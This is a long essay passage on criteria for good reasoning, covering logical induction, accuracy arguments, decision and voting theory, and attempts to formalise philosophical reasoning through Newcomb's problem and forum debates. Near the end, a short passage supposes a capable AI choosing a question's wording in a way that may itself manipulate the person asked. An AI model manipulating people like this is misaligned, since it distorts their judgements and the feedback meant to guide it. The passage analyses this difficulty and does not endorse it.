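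The two arguments rule out the same credences here. Classical results show that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible world. Dragonevskiy extends this to traders with limited powers. If we move a reasoner's credences to the nearest point at which these traders can no longer profit, the Brier score improves in every world by at least the square of the distance moved. In the rain example, each credence moves by 0.1, so the score improves by at least 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and here by exactly that amount. Correcting only the errors that limited traders can exploit therefore still improves accuracy.

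But accuracy arguments have some of the same problems. Mahtani's question about "guaranteed" applies to them too, as *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* makes clear. In their usual form, they also require logical omniscience. If a remote digit of π is a 7, then a credence of 1 in that claim is more accurate than a credence of 0.1 in every logically possible world, so by this argument the sensible credence of 0.1 is irrational. Avoiding this result requires limiting the rival credences to those that someone could find, much as the logical induction criterion limits the traders.

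Solomonoff's loss bound is a standard of accuracy relative to computable predictors only. It works because each prediction can be scored once the next symbol appears, whereas an open mathematical claim may never be settled, so there may be no truth value to score against. Even then, a trader can exploit a difference in price between the claim and its double negation. This seems to me the best reason for using bets in logic, and it has little to do with prudence.

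### Radical probabilism and the fair bookmaker

Demski has also defended a more general view, radical probabilism, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In the version closest to ordinary probability theory, credences must obey the probability axioms at every moment, but they need not change by Bayes' rule. In Jeffrey's example, glimpsing a cloth in poor light may change your opinion of its colour even though you have learned nothing with certainty.

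Radical probabilists have to explain what is wrong with the Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule. Suppose you think a horse has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it rains. A bookie sells you a ticket on the horse for 80 cents and promises a refund if it stays dry. It rains, you lower your estimate to 60 per cent for no stated reason, and the bookie buys the ticket back for 60 cents. The bookie gains 20 cents, and can add a side bet on rain to profit whether or not it rains. But if you had raised your estimate to 90 per cent instead, the bookie would have lost money on the ticket. The scheme is safe only for a bookie who knows in advance which way you will depart from Bayes' rule. Demski considers such a bookie unfair, and holds that a fair one may know your present beliefs but not the outcome or your later beliefs.

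A critic replied that this leaves out the hardest part, an account of what the reasoner could have known. Whether a bookie is fair depends on that, and a full account would amount to a theory of knowledge. Radical probabilists avoid the problem by looking at what the reasoner actually believed, but then the quality of the result depends on how the reasoner was designed. Eells had made much the same complaint in 1990 about Hacking's bookie. The critic extended it to logical induction, arguing that we think a reasoner should be safe from polynomial-time traders because we have an algorithm that achieves this, so we could have asked directly what a reasoner can achieve, without the bets.

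Demski answered that the search for a criterion came first and led to the algorithm. Every such theory has to assume something about which bookies count, and one can then see what follows. I think the critic is right about the general view, which relies mostly on the notion of "what the agent could have known". The objection is weaker against logical induction, because the time limit on traders does not depend on the reasoner's beliefs or on anyone's judgement of fairness. The limit is still a convention, but it is explicit, and the theorems that follow from it were far from obvious in advance.

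### Gambles and elections

Criteria have a longer history in the theory of choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C must be as good as B. Under a condition called independence, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. A person meets these conditions if and only if they choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

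Garrabrant and colleagues compare their criterion to the one behind this theory. Both have the weakness discussed above. A miser and a spendthrift can both satisfy the theory's criterion, since the theorem establishes that a utility function exists but not which outcomes it ranks highest.

The theory also provides an example of a criterion that conflicts with people's judgement. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million as well. The economist Maurice Allais took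 such preferences as evidence against independence, while others think the people are making a mistake. The theorem can't settle that dispute, because it only establishes what follows if we accept the conditions.

In elections, the step of showing that a criterion can be met fails for a set of conditions Kenneth Arrow proposed. He considered rules that turn the voters' rankings of the candidates into one overall ranking. A rule should work for any rankings the voters might have, and it should rank A above B if every voter does. The order of A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter should always get their way. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, two or more.

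Majority voting illustrates the problem. If one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Awarding two points for first place and one for second avoids this circle but breaks another condition. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If the last two voters now move C to the bottom, A wins by 8 to 7, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

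Someone who started with the points system might have defended it for years as a natural method. Starting with the conditions led to a proof that every method violates at least one of them. Such a proof is among the more useful results a list of criteria can produce, because it directs attention to which condition people can best do without. Majority voting, for example, works when the number of voters is odd and they all rank candidates by distance from their own position on a single left-to-right scale.

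### A criterion for choosing actions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents the closest relative of logical induction outside the theory of belief. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards for the other options are left undefined. The critics are hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward.

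An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. It must not overestimate, which means that the average of

estimate − reward

is at most zero in the limit. It must also cover every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate only finitely often, the agent owes it nothing. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total of

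reward − promise

over those tests must fall without limit at the times when the agent rejects it. An agent may thus ignore an attractive promise only if the hypothesis has a sufficiently bad record.

Both conditions are necessary. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating zero, even while choosing badly. But then a hypothesis that recommends a safe option worth 0.6, and promises exactly 0.6, would outbid the agent in every round and always keep its promise. To cover this hypothesis, the agent has to estimate at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds, and to avoid overestimating, it then has to earn that much on average.

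The main theorem shows that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any class of hypotheses that a program can list, provided they all run within a given time limit. The algorithm holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises to deliver, but it can't bid more than its wealth. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. Small allowances let every hypothesis eventually try again. The algorithm takes longer than the hypotheses by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes, so it needs far less computation than the price search in logical induction.

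Several desirable properties follow. If one option always guarantees a certain reward and an efficient program can identify it, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. If an option's reward depends on remote binary digits of π that nobody can predict in the time available, the agent learns to value the option at one half. These properties hold only in the long run, as with logical inductors.

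The choice of criterion also mattered here. Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the amount by which some fixed strategy would have beaten it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a decision problem in which an agent that does not randomise cannot keep its regret low. One option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever it takes, the agent gets 1/2 less than the other option would apparently have paid. An agent that meets their criterion learns to take the certain 1/2 nearly every time. The criterion allows this because it does not take into account what the other option would have paid.

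Agents that satisfy the criterion can still behave very differently and earn very different rewards. Suppose two players each earn 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. A player who always defects is sure of at least 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents satisfying the criterion can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves. One pair may cooperate almost always and earn about 0.7 each. Another may cooperate in one round out of ten, defect together in the rest, and earn about 0.34 each. In both pairs, the advice to defect and expect a reward of 1 can fail its tests if the other player happens to defect in the rounds when it is tested.

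Oesterheld and colleagues welcome this result because many standard learning rules always end in mutual defection. But the criterion permits cooperation without favouring it. Anyone who thinks that good reasoners would cooperate in this game has to add a condition, then prove again that some agent can meet all the conditions together.

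## Applying the method to philosophical questions

A forum user called zhukeepa suggested extending the approach of Garrabrant and colleagues to philosophical reasoning. *My take on agent foundations* (2018) argued that such theoretical work should produce formal definitions of the fuzzy notions we use to judge a reasoner, such as whether it avoids catastrophes. Zhukeepa's precedent was the formal definition of a mathematical proof, which greatly improved people's understanding of logic.

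On this view, the criterion is the important part of logical induction, and the algorithm's role is to prove that the criterion can be met. Loose lists of desiderata lack such a proof and may be impossible to satisfy together. zhukeepa expected that if people ever built an AI they could safely rely on, its reasoning would meet the criterion but look very little like the published algorithm.

### Intuitions as data

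When Wei Dai questioned the proposal in the comments, zhukeepa replied that philosophy is like science, except that the data are our intuitions about what a concept should mean, and these are very sparse and noisy. The hypotheses are definitions or criteria that try to capture those intuitions. For logical uncertainty, the desiderata are data points, and the logical induction criterion is a hypothesis that fits most of them. Utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, each fit a good share of our moral intuitions, though zhukeepa thinks both leave much to be desired. In this view, philosophers make progress when a simple new theory fits the data much better than the old ones.

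Philosophers call a similar procedure reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes it as a back-and-forth between general principles and judgements about cases. Suppose someone defines knowledge as justified true belief. You then read the time from a clock that, unknown to you, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, but most people would not say you know the time. A philosopher can then change the definition or give up the intuition. Intuitions carry limited weight and the simplicity of the principles also counts, so philosophers may still disagree about which compromise to accept.

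The comparison with science is weakest in deciding which data to discard. The preferences that Allais described are either evidence against the independence condition or noise, and we can't determine which by proving a theorem. A physicist who suspects a bad reading can repeat the measurement with a better instrument, but people asked again about the same lottery mostly give the same answers. According to zhukeepa, choosing the right data is part of the skill of not being confused by words, and philosophers disagree mainly because most people are extremely confused.

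Wei Dai asked where the intuitions come from. People have different ones, and having good ones seems to be an important part of being a good philosopher, but rationality does not obviously supply them. Wei Dai also gave another explanation for the disagreement, which is that philosophy has no foundations everyone accepts, so one can attack any theory by attacking its assumptions. Other disciplines also tend to pass their hardest foundational questions on to philosophy.

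The two also disagreed about what the research would achieve if it succeeded. Wei Dai thought that work on logical uncertainty and decision theory improves rationality in general, but that MIRI could solve every open problem on its agenda and still not know how to build an AI that is good at philosophy. zhukeepa suspected that enough rationality brings philosophical ability with it, and vice versa. Wei Dai doubted this, and imagined a robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a loudspeaker. The robot could work out and announce what rationality requires without changing its behavior.

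### Epistemic pits

The most precise claim in *My take on agent foundations* is about "epistemic pits", errors that a reasoner cannot escape. According to zhukeepa, meeting the logical induction criterion is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding them, because every such pit corresponds to a pattern in the prices that some trader could exploit forever. For example, a market that prices each theorem at 60 cents until its proof appears never corrects this pattern, so a trader can make unlimited profits by buying theorems and waiting for their proofs. zhukeepa presents the equivalence as an intuition, without proof, and the criterion is in fact neither necessary nor sufficient.

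A reasoner can meet the criterion and still be wrong forever. For example, we can extend the axioms of arithmetic with the false sentence "the original axioms lead to a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the extended set is consistent if arithmetic is, so it has a logical inductor. The price of the added sentence approaches $1. A trader who knew the sentence was false could sell shares in it every day and never profit, because once the deductive process has revealed the sentence, it is true in every plausible world. The inductor therefore stays wrong about whether the original axioms are consistent, although it still learns that no proof of any particular length reaches a contradiction.

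The criterion therefore does not protect against errors in the axioms. This matters more in philosophy than in arithmetic, because formalizing a philosophical debate would turn the assumptions that philosophers most want to question into axioms.

Some trader must also be able to find the error in the time available. Suppose a program that takes exponential time can predict certain remote digits of π, but no efficient rule does better than chance. A logical inductor may then keep assigning a probability of 10 per cent to each claim of the form "this digit is a 7" on the day assigned to that claim, even though the slower program can predict the digit. One could refuse to call this a pit, but then the definition of a pit already includes the time limit on traders, and the equivalence is less informative than it seemed.

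A reasoner can also fail the criterion without being in a pit. Suppose the language describes an endless string of bits about which the deductive process never reveals anything. A reasoner prices every finite string as if a fair coin had produced it, and never changes a price. Its prices are coherent, but they form a constant market, so it fails the criterion. The reasoner may be too confident that the bits follow no pattern, but no evidence will ever count against its prices.

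zhukeepa hoped that people could use the equivalence to verify formally that a reasoning process avoids pits, even if the process runs on neural networks that nobody can interpret. Another commenter replied that verification was not a main motivation for the research. Logical induction helps us understand what good reasoning is, so that people who build reasoners are not "flying blind". The commenter quoted a comparison with engineers who want to build a space rocket before anyone has developed calculus or orbital mechanics. They might get something off the planet after enough explosions, but to succeed on the first attempt they would need the theory, mainly in order to know what they were doing at all.

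The commenter's claim is easier to defend, since no general method can decide whether a given program meets the criterion. The comparison with rocketry is still somewhat too favorable to the criterion. An engineer can use orbital mechanics to calculate how much fuel a particular flight needs, but the criterion alone does not determine what a reasoner should believe on a particular day.

### A trial on Newcomb's problem

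Newcomb's problem is a good test of the method because it has divided philosophers for decades. You face two boxes, an open one that contains $1,000 and a closed one, and you may take the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both boxes receive $11,000. But the predictor has already acted, so whatever the closed box contains, people get $1,000 more by taking both.

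A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) was surprised that someone admitted that one-boxers end up richer and still argued for taking both boxes. Another commenter replied that the description of the problem practically states that one-boxers end up richer, so anyone surprised by this has probably misunderstood two-boxers. Some two-boxers believe that a fully determined choice is not free. They reason that nobody can choose the laws of physics or the history of the universe, so if these already fix what they will do, they have nothing to decide, and to whatever extent they are free, they take the extra $1,000.

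To apply logical induction to Newcomb's problem, we have to specify the sentences, what settles a share in each, and who the traders are. Some candidate sentences are easy to settle. "One-boxers receive more on average" follows from the numbers in the problem, so its price goes to $1, and both sides agree with it. The prices of two theorems about expected payoffs also go to $1. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff if you treat your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, and taking both is better by exactly $1,000 if you hold the probability of a full box fixed.

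The two sides disagree about the sentence R, "it is rational to take one box". We can add a symbol for "rational" to the language, but unless some axiom connects it to something else, the deductive process will never output R or its negation. Worlds where R is true and worlds where R is false will then both remain plausible forever.

The traders are efficient programs, and one of them can contain everything ever written about Newcomb's problem. This does not help it much. It can buy R because of the best argument for one-boxing, but nothing ever happens to make the purchase profitable on the basis of that argument. It can make money if the price of R keeps swinging, conflicts with the prices of related sentences, or approaches $0 or $1.

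The theorems therefore determine very little about R. Its price must converge to a limit strictly between $0 and $1. In the limit, the prices of R and its negation must add up to $1, and R's price must be at least as high as that of any sentence that implies it. The complexity bounds that Garrabrant and colleagues prove contain an unknown constant, so they do not rule out a price of $0.01 or $0.99.

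The designer of the algorithm can even choose the limit, at least roughly. Suppose we add to the trading firm a trader with plenty of money that buys R below 19 cents and sells it above 21. The other traders can lose at most $2 together, and the price search limits the whole firm's gains to $1, so the new trader can never be more than $3 ahead. To hold the price above 21 cents, the others would have to keep buying shares from the new trader for at least 21 cents each. It would keep all of this money in worlds where R is false, so the others can never own more than 14 of its shares. If they sell shares back to it below 19 cents, it makes a sure profit, which cannot continue forever either. A similar limit stops the others from holding the price below 19 cents.

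The price therefore settles between 19 and 21 cents. The new trader can lose only a limited amount, so the proof that the market meets the criterion still holds. Replacing 19 and 21 with 89 and 91 gives another logical inductor, with about 90 per cent confidence in one-boxing.

Adding either of two axioms would settle R. Let E be the principle that a rational person treats their own choice as evidence about what is in the box, and C the principle that they treat its contents as fixed. E implies R, and C implies its negation. Conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom gives another logical inductor, so a single market can price R under either principle. The price approaches $1 conditional on E and $0 conditional on C.

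Suppose the market's limiting prices are 30 cents for E, 60 cents for C and 10 cents for "neither", and the conditional price of R given "neither" is 50 cents. The price of R must then be 30 + 5 = 35 cents. This kind of consistency is useful, and philosophers do not always achieve it. But E is as undecided as R was, and a wealthy trader could have set its price in the same way.

The results about undecided sentences and conditioning are theorems, but the claim that R is an undecided sentence is a judgement about how to translate the dispute, and a one-boxer may reject it. If "rational" means "leaving people better off on average", then R follows from the numbers. Two-boxers would reject that definition, and no trader can exploit them for doing so.

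### Settling the question with money

We could instead test each piece of advice against the rewards that follow it, as Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion for choosing actions does. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with rewards scaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1. One hypothesis recommends taking one box, with a promised reward of 0.98. As long as the predictor remains 99 per cent reliable in the rounds where the agent tests this advice, the average reward is about 0.989, which exceeds the promised 0.98. The agent may then reject the hypothesis only finitely often and, to avoid overestimating its own rewards, must earn at least 0.98 on average. Taking both boxes earns about 0.011, so the agent has to take one box nearly every time.

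One-boxing wins here because we chose to settle the bets by payoffs, which assumes, as one-boxers do, that the money shows who chose rationally. Two-boxers already accepted that one-boxers get more money, but they deny that this shows who chose rationally, because the predictor rewards people for being predictable in a particular way.

A commenter on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argued that good philosophy should make you stronger, and expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. The commenter added that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against reality. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and for examples of people who had done it successfully. The commenter mentioned practical decision making and a better understanding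 of one's own values. These are real gains, but such experience would not help with Newcomb's problem, because the two sides already agree about everything observable.

### Letting people settle the bets

Most philosophical questions have no payoffs to measure, so we might ask people to settle them. Suppose a panel of philosophers votes on R from time to time, and the deductive process reveals each result as an established sentence. No program computes the votes, so we can use the amended criterion that lets traders see evidence.

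A deductive process never removes a sentence, so the method fails if the panel reverses even one vote. If the panel votes for R on day 10, the price of R goes to $1, even if the whole panel has doubts the following week. If it later votes against R on day 500, the deductive process contains both R and its negation, and no plausible worlds remain. A trader's gains count only in plausible worlds, so none count from day 500 on, and no trader can have gained an unlimited amount in the first 499 days. No trader therefore exploits any market, and every market is a logical inductor, even one that prices everything at zero forever.

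We can avoid this by dating the votes, so that the deductive process reveals "the panel voted for R on day 10" instead of R. The panel can then change its mind without causing a contradiction, and the market can learn to forecast the panel's votes, including its fashions and mistakes. But the deductive process no longer decides R, and the criterion does not require the market to treat a vote for R as evidence for R. A market could keep R's price at 5 cents however many votes R receives, as if the panel were reliably wrong.

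One could also bet on the panel's final opinion, using the sentence "from some day on, the panel always votes for R". The votes alone can never settle this bet, because any finite record, even a thousand votes in a row for R, is compatible with both the sentence and its negation. Wei Dai describes a similar situation in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, using the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of machines that can edit their earlier output. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and the right answer is showing, even if it never halts. Someone watching it can't tell whether the current answer is the last one. Wei Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this, since people keep changing their minds in response to an endless stream of arguments.

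Logical inductors also converge without any signal, because no program can compute a time by which they will have converged on each theorem. In mathematics, however, a proof eventually determines what the share pays. Wei Dai similarly says that a proof can end any mathematical debate, perhaps after a couple of extra rounds to find and repair mistakes, but that possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle all philosophical problems. If so, we cannot simply pay out on whichever side is winning a debate about R after ten rounds, because traders would learn to forecast the result of the tenth round, which an eleventh might have reversed.

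*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of the experience. The logical induction algorithm keeps adding and evaluating traders, but its evaluation rule never changes. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to a philosopher coming to distrust intuitions about far-fetched cases and judging every theory differently from then on.

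Wei Dai used this model to warn against the shortcut of training a machine to evaluate arguments as people do and then searching for the arguments it rates most highly. This omits how people propose arguments, for which there is little training data, and how their thinking changes, which nobody can observe directly. One commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning, improving them, and acting on conclusions that are acceptable under most of them. Wei Dai thought this much riskier than understanding what philosophy is, because all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, since nobody yet knows they exist.

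### Learning from judgements that may be wrong

Human verdicts might still be useful if the reasoner treats them as fallible evidence. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) asks how a machine could learn correct behaviour when every source of information about it is imperfect. The main example is language. People make mistakes when they speak, their corrections are sometimes wrong, and linguists have never written down all the rules of grammar. None of these sources defines correct English, yet nearly every child learns it, and some become better writers than their teachers.

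Demski discusses ways to give a learner uncertain feedback. Under Jeffrey's rule, the teacher specifies the learner's new probability. With what Demski calls virtual evidence, the teacher specifies only how strong the evidence is. If a vote counts as nine-to-one evidence for R, a reasoner who gave R 50 per cent moves to 90 per cent, and one who gave it 10 per cent moves to 50. Later votes can reverse the change. This would solve the problem of the panel that changes its mind, but someone still has to decide how strong the evidence from a vote is.

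Demski therefore also wants the learner to learn how to interpret the feedback. It might discover, for example, that a teacher's judgement is worse right before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" sometimes mean that it is bad. But a method for interpreting feedback could be wrong, and so could the method for learning that method. Adding a level seems to help, but it leaves a new rule to specify. Demski proposes that a single process should learn at all these levels together, and that people should be able to criticise how it reached an answer as well as the answer itself.

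Solomonoff's mixture handles such criticism badly. Suppose two programs that begin the same way have weights of 1/4 each, and an unrelated program has 1/2. A teacher rules out one of the similar programs because it reasons badly. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 raises the unrelated program to 2/3 and the other similar program to 1/3, even though a sensible learner would have become more suspicious of the similar one.

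Demski sketches a system built from quantilizers to show that the list of demands might not be impossible to meet, and calls the sketch an initial stab. A quantilizer takes a range of options believed to be mostly safe, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of always taking the best. This limits the damage if the value estimates are wrong. In Demski's system, further quantilizers would choose the range of options, the ranking and the percentage, and a single process would stand in for the endless series of levels.

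*Learning Normativity* thus contains desiderata and the beginnings of an algorithm, but no criterion from which the desiderata follow. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski was fairly satisfied with the list but not with the explanation of why its items mattered, though he felt they were more than a "grab-bag of cool stuff". Researchers on logical uncertainty were in much the same position before 2016, except that a proof eventually shows whether a mathematical belief was right, whereas Demski's learner has no such source of correct answers.

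### Whether philosophy needs its own definition

The search for a formal definition may be unnecessary. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, advance it by small steps. When someone claims that philosophy is different, Williamson usually replies that the claim misdescribes philosophy or the other sciences, or that the difference is very small.

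*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues from this view that if we can build AI systems that do the natural and formal sciences, we can also build ones that do philosophy. Its reasons are that the methods largely overlap and that many copies of a system could work on small problems at the same time. The post's author wanted to share the argument but thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right.

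Wei Dai answered that we have formal accounts of science (Solomonoff induction) and mathematics (logic and set theory). Both are very far from perfect, but we have nothing remotely like them for philosophy. If philosophy is just another science, we need to explain why we understand its nature so much less well.

A defender of Williamson could point out that mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down complete formal rules for proofs, so the lack of a formal account does not show that a subject is different in kind. That seems right, but mathematicians already agreed about most proofs, and this agreement gave the later definition something to fit. Philosophers have no such agreement about Newcomb's problem.

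Another commenter on the post said that mathematicians define points and lines and then take the definitions for granted, whereas philosophers also study how we form categories. Someone objected that all sciences use words, so the difference is at most one of degree. This matters in practice for logical induction, because someone has to fix the language before trading begins. Traders can bet on any sentence in that language, but they cannot add a concept that it cannot express. In Newcomb's problem, some of the disagreement is about what counts as a free choice, so the choice of vocabulary may already favour one side.

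In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis regards the search for concepts as the core of philosophical reasoning and tries to formalise it. Good concepts summarise what the parts of a subject have in common, so that once we know the summary, the parts are roughly independent and we can study each separately. For instance, knowing that something is a tree tells us about its general shape and material, but not details such as its number of leaves. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, but they had to give it positive mass in some experiments and negative mass in others, a sign that the concept was bad.

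A proposed set of concepts can fail this test, so it could serve as a criterion for the step that logical induction leaves out. The test works best where there are many observations to compare, as in chemistry. Ruthenis also leaves open how to choose the things to be summarised, and much of the dispute over a concept like rationality is about that choice.

Carlsmith doubts that every philosophical question has an objectively correct method. Much of philosophy extends our concepts to cases they did not previously cover. For example, different ways of extending the same moral ideas may give different answers about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and perhaps none is uniquely correct. We may still care about one way because it is ours. Teaching it to an AI might then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. In ethics we also never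 get empirical feedback. We can observe which opinions people come to share, but not whether those opinions are right.

Carlsmith also describes a difficulty for any scheme in which people settle the bets. Suppose a very capable AI wants to know whether some way of influencing a person counts as manipulation, and it can foresee that the person will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another. The AI must choose a wording to find out what the person thinks, and that choice may itself be manipulative. Paying out on the answer would reward whoever chose the wording.

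Carlsmith argues that we need to take the next few steps well, and that we can live with many philosophical mistakes and correct them later. He does not conclude that we must first solve philosophy, or even be confident about what procedure would solve it. This makes a partial criterion more attractive. A rule that catches only incoherent answers would not settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, but it could expose a reasoner whose answer changes when the same question is reworded.

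Some people doubt that a full criterion would have anything to capture. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought it plausible that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people improvise their methods based on their background and surroundings. Wei Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people were studying it. If so, a criterion could at most describe good philosophy relative to one group's way of reflecting, much as a logical inductor is always defined relative to a particular deductive process.
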